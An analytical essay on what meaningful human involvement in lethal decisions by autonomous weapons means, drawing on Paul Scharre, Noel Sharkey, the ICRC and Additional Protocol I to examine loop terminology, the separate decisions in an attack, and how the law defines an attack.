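# Meaningful human involvement in lethal decisions by autonomous weapons: legal, moral and practical forms

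## What "humans involved" leaves open

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Militaries have had limited versions since the 1980s, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss the wider use of such weapons, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They disagree about whether new rules are needed, but many endorse some version of the demand that humans stay involved when a weapon can choose whom to kill. They can easily endorse this demand because it leaves most questions about human involvement open.

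Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. He is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (March 2020), the host said the case he found most compelling was the one for keeping humans in decisions about killing. Scharre answered that people on all sides oversimplify, and that those who want humans involved need to answer the question "humans involved where?"

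His example was a self-driving car with no steering wheel. The passenger does not drive but is still involved, by telling the car where to go. Software decides when to brake and change lanes, and perhaps which route to take. A law requiring "human involvement in driving" would permit both this car and an ordinary one.

People design an autonomous weapon, build it, write the rules by which it picks targets, and launch it for some purpose. Taken literally, then, the demand for human involvement excludes only robots that build other robots and act outside human control. Nobody in the Geneva talks is proposing to buy such systems.

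Officials do rely on the literal reading. In June 2026, after President Trump had ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", as War on the Rocks has pointed out. On a generous reading, the official's statement is still true, because anyone who uses a capability is a human operator, but it would also be true of a weapon that hunted for targets alone for a week.

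People who work with these weapons do not share an understanding that "humans involved" means a person approves each target. General Mike Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, said in 2021 that for lethal force against a person "you have to have a human in that decision-making process", and he took this to be within current policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the press report that called it official policy, because the Pentagon had no such requirement. Murray also did not say whether the human approves the target, the area or the whole mission. Anyone who does mean approval of every target has to say whether they want to forbid the automatic air and missile defences that at least 30 countries already operate.

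So a usable demand for human involvement has to specify which decision is reserved for a person, what the person does about it (approves it, watches and can stop it, or sets limits beforehand), and why. In the car example, the rule could be "A licensed driver must be able to brake, because the sensors sometimes miss cyclists." An engineer can build to that rule and an inspector can check it. Because the rule includes its reason, it is also clear that it would lapse once the sensors reliably detected cyclists.

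Two AI companies took positions on military use in February 2026, but only one named the decision at issue. Anthropic refused to supply its models for fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's AI is not reliable enough to automate selecting and engaging targets. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains a clause that bars the Pentagon from using the company's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause does not by itself reserve any particular decision for a person, and Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI has other safeguards, chiefly that it keeps its models in the cloud and off the weapons themselves.

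### Defining the weapon by what it does

Some of the confusion starts with the word "autonomous". In *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021), a Metis interview for the Bundeswehr University Munich, Scharre said that engineers cannot agree on a definition and that diplomats argue heatedly about autonomous systems while talking about different things. Some picture the Terminator, while others picture a robot vacuum cleaner with a gun on it. He thinks both are probably bad ideas, the first because it may be too sophisticated and the second because it is not smart enough.

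A common response is to sort machines by sophistication. A tripwire is then automatic, a programmable thermostat is automated, and a self-driving car is autonomous because it works towards a goal. Scharre considers it largely fruitless to define autonomous weapons along this scale. People tend to call a machine autonomous while it is unbuilt or mysterious. Once they can see how it works, they call it "automated" because it only follows its program, which is true of every machine on the scale.

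Sophistication is also the wrong thing to measure. A toaster and a mine are both very simple automatic devices, as Scharre told delegates in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), and the difference between them is the task. The chess computer Deep Blue played chess on its own without self-awareness. A weapon can likewise choose targets on its own without being intelligent, though it may choose them badly.

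Scharre's own definition is based on function. An autonomous weapon senses its surroundings, identifies targets, decides whether to attack, and carries out the attack, all by itself. He uses "decides" to mean only that the machine chooses based on its programming and sensor data. The Pentagon's definition is similar. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes it as expressly including weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

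Under this definition, an autonomous weapon need not be futuristic or especially intelligent. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radar emitters, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. An advanced AI system that only sorts satellite pictures is not an autonomous weapon under this definition.

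### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role while a machine performs a task. With a *human in the loop*, the machine stops and waits for a person's approval. Scharre's example is a computer backup that will not start until somebody clicks OK. Similarly, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire until a person has approved the attack on that target.

With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A thermostat works like this when somebody is at home. It turns the heating on and off by itself, but a resident can change the setting. When the resident goes out, the same thermostat runs with the *human out of the loop*, because for some period nobody can intervene. For a weapon, too, the difference depends on how long it operates before a person could step in, and whether that person could do so before the harm occurs.

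The Pentagon classifies a weapon that waits for approval of each target as "semi-autonomous", but it classifies a supervised weapon as autonomous, however attentive the supervisor is.

Phrases such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" only make sense for one task at a time, though people apply them to whole weapons. Militaries have used "fire and forget" missiles for over 70 years. Nobody can call such a missile back after release, so the human is out of the loop for the flight and the final homing. But a person launched it at a specific target, so the human was in the loop for the choice of target. In the CNAS talk, Scharre advised asking of each task whether a person does it, the machine does it under supervision, or the machine does it with nobody able to intervene.

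Examining a weapon's hardware also does not reveal the human role in its use. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can run entire missions on their own. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each potential target, which would put the human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a military's choice to let a system act alone matters as much as the system's ability to do so.

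Others use "in the loop" differently from Scharre. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, quotes the new text as describing current "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". That is nearly the reverse of Scharre's usage, in which the machine may well act first and a person must approve the next step. Under the doctrine's wording, someone who launches a weapon and walks away has arguably initiated the action. OpenAI promises that cleared OpenAI personnel will be "in the loop", but these are the supplier's engineers and researchers, not the people who decide on an attack.

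Even in its strict sense, the phrase describes a person's position, not the quality of what they do there. Scharre writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that humans were in the loop both times the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003, and that automation had contributed to their failure to understand how the system worked.

Software can also shape an attack without being part of any weapon. A *decision-support system* finds or ranks possible targets, or suggests courses of action, for people to decide on. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines classified and open sources for senior commanders. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09 under President Biden, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that this software worries him more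 than a rogue drone swarm does, because commanders may trust its recommendations more than its reliability warrants. Neither a rule about autonomous weapons nor a bare requirement for human involvement would restrict this software, since a person makes the decision.

### Starting from the person

That leaves the reason for wanting a person there. Part of it is legal. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs how wars are fought, and three of its rules come up constantly in this debate:

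- Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives and never civilians.
- Proportionality forbids an attack that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage expected from it.
- Precautions are the feasible steps that those who plan or carry out an attack must take to spare civilians.

No court can try a machine for breaking these rules, so the duty to comply stays with people, though what that duty requires of them remains open.

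Some of the reasons for involving humans are moral. One could hold that a person ought to weigh a life before ending it, even an enemy soldier's, though no treaty is worded that way. Scharre takes this view seriously but insists that the soldiers who make this judgment suffer trauma and guilt as a result. Other reasons are practical: weapons malfunction, enemies deceive them, and machines reacting to one another could escalate a crisis faster than anyone can stop it.

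These reasons do not always apply together. Scharre reminded the delegates in 2015 that an act can be legal but immoral, or legal and moral but unwise. An autonomous weapon deployed undersea, far from shore, raises less concern about civilian casualties because few civilians are there. But the risk that two navies' autonomous weapons might accidentally start a war is at least as great there as elsewhere.

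In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) asked the CCW's expert group to suppose that it had all the technology it could imagine, and then asked, "what decisions would we still want people to make in war, and why?" He wanted to find out which reasons for human involvement would last as technology improved. Many states had already called for "meaningful" or "appropriate" human control or judgment, but he cared less about the adjective than about the answer to his question.

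He starts from the person because the technology changes quickly. In 2016, when the delegates had last met, DeepMind had just released AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go from 30 million human moves and beat the top human player. Eighteen months later, its successor learned without any human games, and after three days of playing against itself it beat the 2016 version 100 games to zero. A rule based on what machines can do in a given year may soon forbid a weapon that would have spared civilians, or permit one that turns out to be disastrous.

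Scharre draws a warning from early bans on poison gas, which covered gas fired in artillery shells but not gas released from canisters. In the First World War, the German army set out canisters and opened the valves. This was technically permissible, though not very practical, since somebody had to stand beside the canister and risk breathing the gas.

The example shows the danger of tying a rule to a piece of equipment. It gives weaker support for tying the rule to a person, because a human-centred rule can have a similar gap. An operator who approves every target without looking has also complied. Scharre's premise that "the human stays the same" may hold for what people *ought* to decide, but what they are *able* to decide changes with the speed and number of the machines. By 2026 he was himself predicting that people would no longer be able to supervise everything AI does in war and would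 have to trust it.

The thought experiment is more useful for sorting objections. A machine that never mistook civilians for soldiers would remove the objection that autonomous weapons make this mistake, but not the objection that nobody weighed the victim's life. Better technology could also remove Amodei's objection, and he accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. The same is true of much of Scharre's own recent argument. In the 2026 CNAS essay, he wants rules for military AI because militaries need weapons that function as intended, and he denies that autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical. But he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that keeping humans in control of warfare would probably be valuable even if AI became the better thinker.

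Unreliability can still be a valid reason for requiring a person. Governments have to regulate the weapons that exist now, and a requirement that will lapse one day is binding until then. Its drafters should specify what evidence would end it.

Horowitz argues that US and treaty law already require human responsibility for any use of force, whether with a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. For him, the remaining question is whether a given system works at least as well as the weapons it would replace. That is a reasonable test for deciding which weapons to buy. But if the same responsibility applies to both the bow and the autonomous weapon, it cannot by itself determine which of the archer's decisions an operator may hand over to the machine.

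## The separate decisions in one attack

To judge the human role in an attack, an assessor first has to list the decisions involved and note who or what makes each one. Most attacks involve nine. Engineers design and test the weapon. Leaders issue rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and against whom their military may use force. Staff draw up a target list and choose a weapon for each target. Someone activates the weapon. A person or a machine then selects the particular target, decides to fire on it, and may call the attack off. People review the attack afterwards.

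A soldier with a rifle may make several of these decisions alone in a few seconds. In the Metis interview, Scharre contrasted this with a warship launching a cruise missile. Targeteers research possible targets and work out what to strike. Other people approve their choices, which then go on the target list. Someone decides to carry out the strike. People on the ship plan it, a commander authorises the launch, and someone else may press the button.

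The person who presses the button performs the most visible act but probably has the least choice. They would press the same button if software had drawn up the target list. Every later human step can also fail to catch a mistake on the list. In 1999 American planners got the location of a Yugoslav military supply office in Belgrade wrong, and the aircrew hit the location they were given, which was the Chinese embassy. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* pairs this case with another in which people made every decision, the shooting down of two US Black Hawk helicopters by American fighter jets in 1994.

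CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, similarly concluded from its studies of real operations that human control over the trigger pull alone would not adequately protect civilians. Many participants in the Geneva talks were relying on such control.

### The same list for a weapon that searches

The ship could instead launch a weapon that flies to an area, looks for one type of target and attacks what it finds, with no link back to the crew. Israel's Harpy attacks radars this way.

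| Decision | Cruise missile against a listed target | Weapon that searches an area |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Engineers and testers | Engineers and testers |
| Rules of engagement | Political and military leaders | Political and military leaders |
| Target list | Targeteers and approvers, who name a specific target | Targeteers and approvers, who name a type of target and an area |
| Choice of weapon | Planners | Planners |
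| Activation | The commander, then whoever presses the button | The commander, then whoever presses the button |
| Selection of the particular target | Targeteers and approvers, before launch | **The machine, after launch** |
| Firing on that target | The commander, by launching | **The machine** |
| Calling off | People until launch, then often nobody | People until launch, then nobody |
| Review afterwards | People | People |

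Only two of the nine decisions have moved to the machine, selecting the particular target and firing on it. People select a cruise missile's target before they activate the missile, but they activate the searching weapon before it selects a target, so the commander authorises the launch without knowing what the weapon will hit. If the machine cannot assess facts about that particular target, such as who is standing next to it, those facts cannot affect the decision to fire.

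How much this matters depends on the target. Sari (2026) notes that militaries have so far used such systems mainly against targets such as enemy missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places.

A weapon can also search for targets without taking over either decision. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) describes CODE, an American project that lets one person supervise a group of drones. On a search-and-destroy mission, the operator draws a box on the map, confirms each target the drones find, and then authorises the attack. Target selection can itself be divided further. CNAS (2021) lists acquiring, tracking, identifying and prioritising targets, alerting the operator to them, timing the shot and guiding the munition as separate functions, and a machine can perform any of them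 without performing the rest.

Davidovic doubts that it matters morally whether a person picks each target. Her example is someone in enemy uniform carrying a rocket launcher through known enemy territory towards a friendly base. An operator could select this person based on those facts, or an automatic base defence system could use them as targeting criteria. If the data are equally good, she sees no significant moral difference, and she would require an operator only where the operator makes the system work better.

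Davidovic's equivalence depends heavily on the words "equally good". Whoever writes the criteria has to decide in advance which facts will count, while someone watching can respond to a fact that nobody listed, such as the soldier dropping the launcher and raising both hands. The list of relevant facts may be short enough for the equivalence to hold for warships on the open sea, but this seems much less likely for people on land.

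### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

Even where a person does take part in the last steps, that person may be there to do quite different jobs. In a chapter called "Centaur Warfighting", Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, separates three roles:

- An *essential operator* does something without which the weapon cannot attack accurately and effectively.
- A *moral agent* judges whether the use of force is appropriate, for example whether destroying this target is worth the harm to whatever is near it.
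- A *fail-safe* can step in to change or stop the attack if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

He illustrates them with a mission over Serbia on 17 April 1999. Two American F-15E jets set out to destroy a mobile radar. One launched an AGM-130, a missile that a crew member steers from the aircraft using an infrared camera in the missile's nose. The crew aimed at coordinates from headquarters but could not find the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar.

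The crew filled all three roles at once. The missile needed their steering to be accurate. They judged that the target was not worth a church, and they aborted because the scene did not match the plan. They also corrected an error from the target-list stage, the kind of error that the bomber crew over Belgrade had no way of noticing.

Depending on the equipment, a person may fill some of these roles but not others. A GPS-guided bomb steers itself, so the crew are not essential operators after releasing it. They could still be moral agents and fail-safes if they had a data link to the bomb, a view of the target and enough time to act. An airline pilot is now largely a fail-safe, because automation does most of the flying. When a patient is on life support, machines do the essential work and people make the moral judgment about whether to continue.

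Scharre's military example is C-RAM, a gun system that protects US bases from rockets and mortar shells. It tracks incoming rounds and marks zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. In theory, it could do the whole job safely and lawfully on its own, but an operator checks that each target really is a rocket or mortar shell and presses a button to authorise the shot. The operator is mainly a fail-safe, since destroying a mortar shell takes little moral judgment.

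Scharre expected automation to replace people first as essential operators, often improving accuracy, and thought their roles as moral agents and fail-safes would be far harder to automate. He added that the pressures that lead militaries to automate, such as speed, can also leave a person too little time to perform those two roles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further, arguing that autonomy is most useful where communications have failed and no human can act as a fail-safe.

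### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, offered a finer scale than in, on and out of the loop. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts research on how people supervise machines:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Sharkey considers this the ideal.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses among them. This could be acceptable if the person really deliberates, though a ranked list tempts people to take the top entry.
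3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it. Unacceptable.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. Unacceptable.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement. Unacceptable.

Sharkey rejects level 3 even though, like levels 1 and 2, it has a human in the loop and would satisfy many people who ask for one. His reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Level 4 adds time pressure and reverses the default, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects.

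His ideal, level 1, requires the commander to be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, able to react to any changes since the planning, and able to suspend the attack quickly. A cruise missile that nobody can recall does not meet this standard, however carefully people chose its target. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control*, leave open how far current practice should set the standard, given that human control over existing weapons is already limited.

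Real systems can also be hard to place on the scale. Sharkey blames the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 on a fast veto, which suggests level 4, but Scharre describes humans in the loop, which suggests level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) revised the scale slightly, so that at level 4 a supervisor can override the machine and abort the attack. They would vary the required level with the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its tasks.

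All five levels of the scale concern the last steps of an attack. The scale does not measure how well anyone tested the weapon or chose where to send it.

### Is control over the weapon's whole life enough?

Some military writers think this focus on the last steps is a mistake. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, written for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) defends the literal reading of human involvement, which is that people always control autonomous weapons because people design them and decide when and where to use them. He wants the Pentagon to redefine the loop to include every consideration about design and use. He says this would rule out "the possibility of a weapon not being under human control".

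Deveraux's practical proposals are more useful to a commander than a test that no weapon can fail, because a real unit could fall short of them. He wants certified operators, a trained staff that plans each mission, and a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may run without human contact.

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, makes a more careful case for looking at the whole life of a weapon. In her fictional example, a drone asks an operator to approve a strike on a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. With one second left, while the operator is still deliberating, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. She argues that it would be wrong to examine only the operator's control. A campaign planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, and presumably somebody had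 also designed it to treat no answer as permission.

Designers influence the operator's judgment too. An operator may respond differently to a screen that shows a 95 percent chance that the target is an enemy than to one that shows a 5 percent chance that it is not. Trabucco therefore divides human control among design, operational planning and the engagement, but says she is not claiming that the three together amount to meaningful control.

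Designers also lack information that commanders can have. A designer can know how often the sensors mistook a tractor for a tank in tests, but not that refugees are using a certain road this week, that a friendly patrol is late, or how much destroying one tank would help today's operation. A commander can find these things out, and someone watching the target can know still more, as the crew over Serbia did. Good design cannot replace this information. CNAS (2015) treats design, testing and training as only one of three essential components of human control. The other two are that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure their action is lawful.

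Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that commanders have never controlled every effect of a weapon. Shells go astray, and mines explode long after the soldiers who laid them have left. Deveraux cites an American paper from the 2018 Geneva talks that describes a hypothetical autonomous system able to operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. Using it would be like shelling the complex with artillery.

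This is a good answer to anyone who demands control over every effect, but a weaker one on the choice of target. The artillery comparison works because the whole complex is a military objective, so it hardly matters which part the weapon hits. It would matter a great deal if the area also contained a village. Mines are the closer precedent, because soldiers don't know who the victim will be when they lay one, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines.

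### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre prefers teams in which machines supply speed and precision while people supply judgment. He calls such a team a centaur, after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, think many future teams will more closely resemble the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. In these teams, the machine gives instructions and people carry them out.

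Sparrow and Henschke observe that AI has advanced faster at planning and calculation than robots have at handling objects or crossing rough ground, so it is often easier to replace the person who gives the orders than the person who carries them out. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms decide which goods to ship and tell workers where to find them. The workers could not find the goods unaided, because the system stores them wherever this saves time. Similarly, software on a warship could plan routes, run the air defences and rank targets while sailors load weapons and service engines. Sparrow and Henschke add that commanders may have a moral reason to accept this arrangement if faster machine decisions prevent friendly fire and keep more of their own soldiers alive.

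In Scharre's terms, a sailor who only loads the weapons is an essential operator without being a moral agent or a fail-safe.

The warehouse is imperfect evidence about war, since its managers have already decided what the system is for and no enemy is trying to deceive it. Sparrow also accepts that the two kinds of team can coexist. In a podcast debate with Scharre (U.S. Army War College's *AI*, 2023), he compared war to ride-hailing, where an algorithm tells drivers where to go but people still run the company. In the same way, people might stay in charge of a war while many of those fighting it take orders from software.

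In the same debate, Scharre conceded that the chess example behind his centaur idea no longer held. Scharre (2015) had argued in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* that a human and a computer together played better than either did alone. By 2023, he said, the human "just gets in the way". This undermines the claim that a mixed team will always perform best, but not his other argument, that there may be decisions machines should not make even if they would make them well.

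Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the ability to decide and act is spread across people and machines and emerges from how they interact, so it cannot simply be assigned to one or the other. This complicates the list of nine decisions, where it would be natural to put a single name beside each entry. If an analyst picks a target from a software-generated ranking, the entry should record both the analyst and the software, along with what the analyst could see besides the ranking.

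## What the law requires a person to judge

The law of war binds only people, even when software does part of the work of an attack. Scharre bases his legal case for human involvement on this point. He published it on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, shortly before his book *Army of None* came out in April 2018. The post gives his own view, and the ICRC reads the law more strictly.

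He concedes that the law of war does not specify what part a person must play in a decision to kill. But it does impose duties, and only people can have them. In the lecture covered in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, he said an autonomous weapon is no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle.

The person who launches a weapon, or orders its launch, must make sure that the attack is lawful. That person can leave particular targeting tasks to the machine, but not the decision whether to attack or the judgement that the attack is lawful.

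To make this judgement, the person needs information about the specific attack as well as how the weapon usually performs. The judgement may no longer hold if too much time passes, the weapon crosses a boundary, or circumstances change, so it covers what the weapon does only within certain limits.

Scharre ends up with three conditions for a lawful attack with an autonomous weapon:

1. A person judges whether the attack is lawful.
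2. That person has enough information about the targets, the weapon, the environment and the context to judge this particular attack.
3. The weapon's autonomy has limits in space, time, possible targets and means of attack.

He leaves open how much information is enough and how tight the limits must be. He points out that the rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering is just as open to interpretation, and that states still find it useful.

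### Checking the argument against the law

Most of the rules behind this argument are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The ICRC regards the main rules on attacks as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. Not every state accepts this for every rule. Turkey told the Geneva talks in 2026 that joining a consensus on their text would not mean accepting its wording as settled customary law, according to a United Nations transcript.

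Article 57 of the Protocol places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives, and they must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate, and only a "concrete and direct" military advantage counts in that judgement. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the article does not demand certainty.

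The first step of Scharre's argument, that these duties belong to people, is the safest. The ICRC and the Pentagon agree on it, though they disagree about much else. The ICRC told the Geneva expert group in 2017 that neither the obligations nor the accountability for them can be transferred to a machine, a computer program or a weapon. Scharre quotes a passage from the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's legal guidance for its own personnel, according to which the manual's rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons", since an inanimate object could not take on an obligation.

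The same passage also allows machines to do a great deal. It separates legal determinations, which the law does not require of weapons, from factual ones that a weapon may be able to make, such as whether to fire and which target to select and engage. The ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) draws the line elsewhere. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but treats whether an object is a military objective as a matter for human judgement in context.

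The sensors on a weapon that attacks troop carriers can establish the fact that a vehicle has the shape and heat of a troop carrier, but classifying the vehicle as a military objective is a legal conclusion. If the weapon fires at everything with that shape and heat, somebody has drawn the legal conclusion in advance for every vehicle that matches. Whether this is acceptable depends on how reliably the conclusion follows from the fact.

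Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Warships and military radars qualify by nature and seldom stop qualifying. But a hotel may qualify only while troops are staying there, and a civilian bus only while it carries soldiers. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a house or a school is not in military use. The third update to the American manual, announced in the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes a similar legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

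People are harder to classify in advance. Article 41 forbids attacks on an enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave him unable to defend himself. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender can look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France take it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may lose protection if he does it to help the enemy, but keeps it if he does it for private gain. Nobody can judge these things at launch for people the weapon has yet to encounter. Scharre's requirement of sufficient information is therefore much easier to meet for a weapon that attacks warships than for one that attacks soldiers.

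No article explicitly states his requirement of limits. He infers it from the need for a judgement that stays valid. Article 51 gives the inference some support, because it bans attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A weapon that could go anywhere for any length of time would be hard to use without breaking that ban.

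Article 57 requires attackers to call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Scharre's three conditions do not include this duty. They do not require anyone to watch the weapon or be able to stop it, so a commander could meet all three and then lose contact with it. Militaries already fire missiles that nobody can recall, and the Protocol does not ban them.

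The ICRC says that instructions given before an attack are not a sufficient precaution by themselves. If the attacker could feasibly have used a different weapon that let a person step in to spare civilians, the rules may have required it. This seems right, because otherwise an attacker could escape the duty to call off an attack by choosing a weapon too fast for anyone to stop.

### How large is one attack?

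Scharre argues that a person must approve an *attack*, but he says explicitly that they do not have to approve every target. An attack can include many engagements, and one judgement can cover them all. A weapon that searches for targets and chooses which to strike would then be lawful if a person approved the attack and the weapon's use complied with the other rules.

His textual evidence is Article 49, which defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". He takes the plural "acts" to suggest that one attack can contain several. But the Protocol defines "attacks", also in the plural, so each act could just as well be a separate attack. A sniper who fires a single bullet has carried out an attack under this definition.

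Article 57 provides better evidence. Someone who plans "an attack", in the singular, must verify "the objectives to be attacked", in the plural, so one attack can have several targets. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, also hold that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of isolated parts, and the American manual states the same position. All of this makes sense only if an attack can include more than one strike.

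It is harder to set an upper limit on what counts as one attack. If one attack could last a year and cover a country, a person could satisfy the law by approving it once and then leave the machine to fight the war. Scharre argues that it makes no sense to call a whole war one attack, or to speak of a single attack lasting months. He cites the Red Cross commentary of 1987, which describes an attack as a specific military operation "limited in time and place".

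The commentary has some authority, but it does not bind states. Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann (1987) edited *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, and most of its contributors had attended the treaty negotiations as members of the ICRC delegation. Judges have relied on it. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia repeated the phrase in its judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, which the Case Matrix Network reproduces. But the same paragraph of the judgment cites earlier case law that defined an attack as a course of conduct, which can last a long time. A commander cannot determine from either phrase whether six hours is too long.

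Some cases are clear anyway. Suppose a commander has live video of twelve enemy tanks driving along a desert road, with no other traffic for several kilometres. She launches a weapon that can attack only tanks, only on that stretch of road and only for the next twenty minutes. The weapon selects which tank to hit first and where to go after that. Although there may be twelve engagements, she can judge the whole attack before it starts, because she knows what the targets are, what is near them and why destroying them matters today, and because the attack will be over before much can change.

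The chair of the 2026 Geneva talks made a similar distinction when explaining which weapons the draft text covers. According to the United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a group of targets that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system picks. A weapon that could attack only a formation determined by the attackers would apparently fall outside the draft's description of autonomous weapons.

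Now suppose the commander releases the weapon over a border district for a month, with instructions to attack any military vehicle it finds. These instructions also limit the mission to an area, a period and a type of target. But by the third week refugees may be using the roads, the enemy may have handed some of its trucks to a relief agency, and a ceasefire may be hours away. The commander could not have known any of this at launch. Describing the mission as thirty separate attacks, one for each day, would not help, because a person would have judged only the first of them on current information.

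These two cases show that a mission's limits have to be tight enough for what the commander knew at launch to remain a sound basis for the last engagement. Working out how a mission's area and duration affect the number of possible mistakes is a job for engineers as much as lawyers, but the legal test is whether the commander's original judgement still holds.

The amount of civilian harm the law permits also depends on how many strikes count as one attack. Suppose a weapon destroys ten tanks in a day. Nine are in open desert, and the tenth is beside a block of flats, where the explosion kills twelve civilians. A lawyer assessing this strike alone compares the twelve deaths with the advantage of destroying one tank, and may well find the harm excessive. If all ten strikes count as one attack, the lawyer compares the twelve deaths with the advantage of destroying ten tanks. An attacker can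 therefore gain by defining the attack as broadly as possible.

There can also be legitimate reasons to define an attack broadly. Destroying one radar may achieve little if its neighbours still cover the same airspace, while destroying six could open a route for aircraft. The ICRC considers a similar case, in which loitering weapons search for and attack radars as part of a larger operation against an enemy's air defences. It accepts that the attacker may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation, provided that the operation is finite and the strikes are related, for example because they serve to destroy a single composite objective. If the strikes are unrelated, each must be justified by its own expected advantage.

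### One attack for every engagement

The ICRC's general position is nevertheless that every engagement is a separate attack. In its view, an attack occurs whenever an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, with one strike or several at once, and begins when a human activates the weapon. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about what constitutes an attack and when one starts.

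It argues that people have to make the legal assessments, and that with a weapon that selects its own targets they can only do so before activation. It also compares these weapons to landmines, since a CCW protocol applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine, not from the moment somebody steps on it.

This reading has the odd consequence that a commander who activates the weapon begins an unknown number of attacks, some against targets nobody has seen yet and some that will never take place. But it also removes the incentive to define a single attack broadly.

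The ICRC holds that the user must assess, when activating the weapon, every strike that could happen anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, whatever may trigger it. The user must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes during that time. The ICRC argues that this is possible only under strict constraints, because otherwise there are too many possible outcomes to assess. It does not derive from existing law a requirement that a person approve each target as the weapon finds it.

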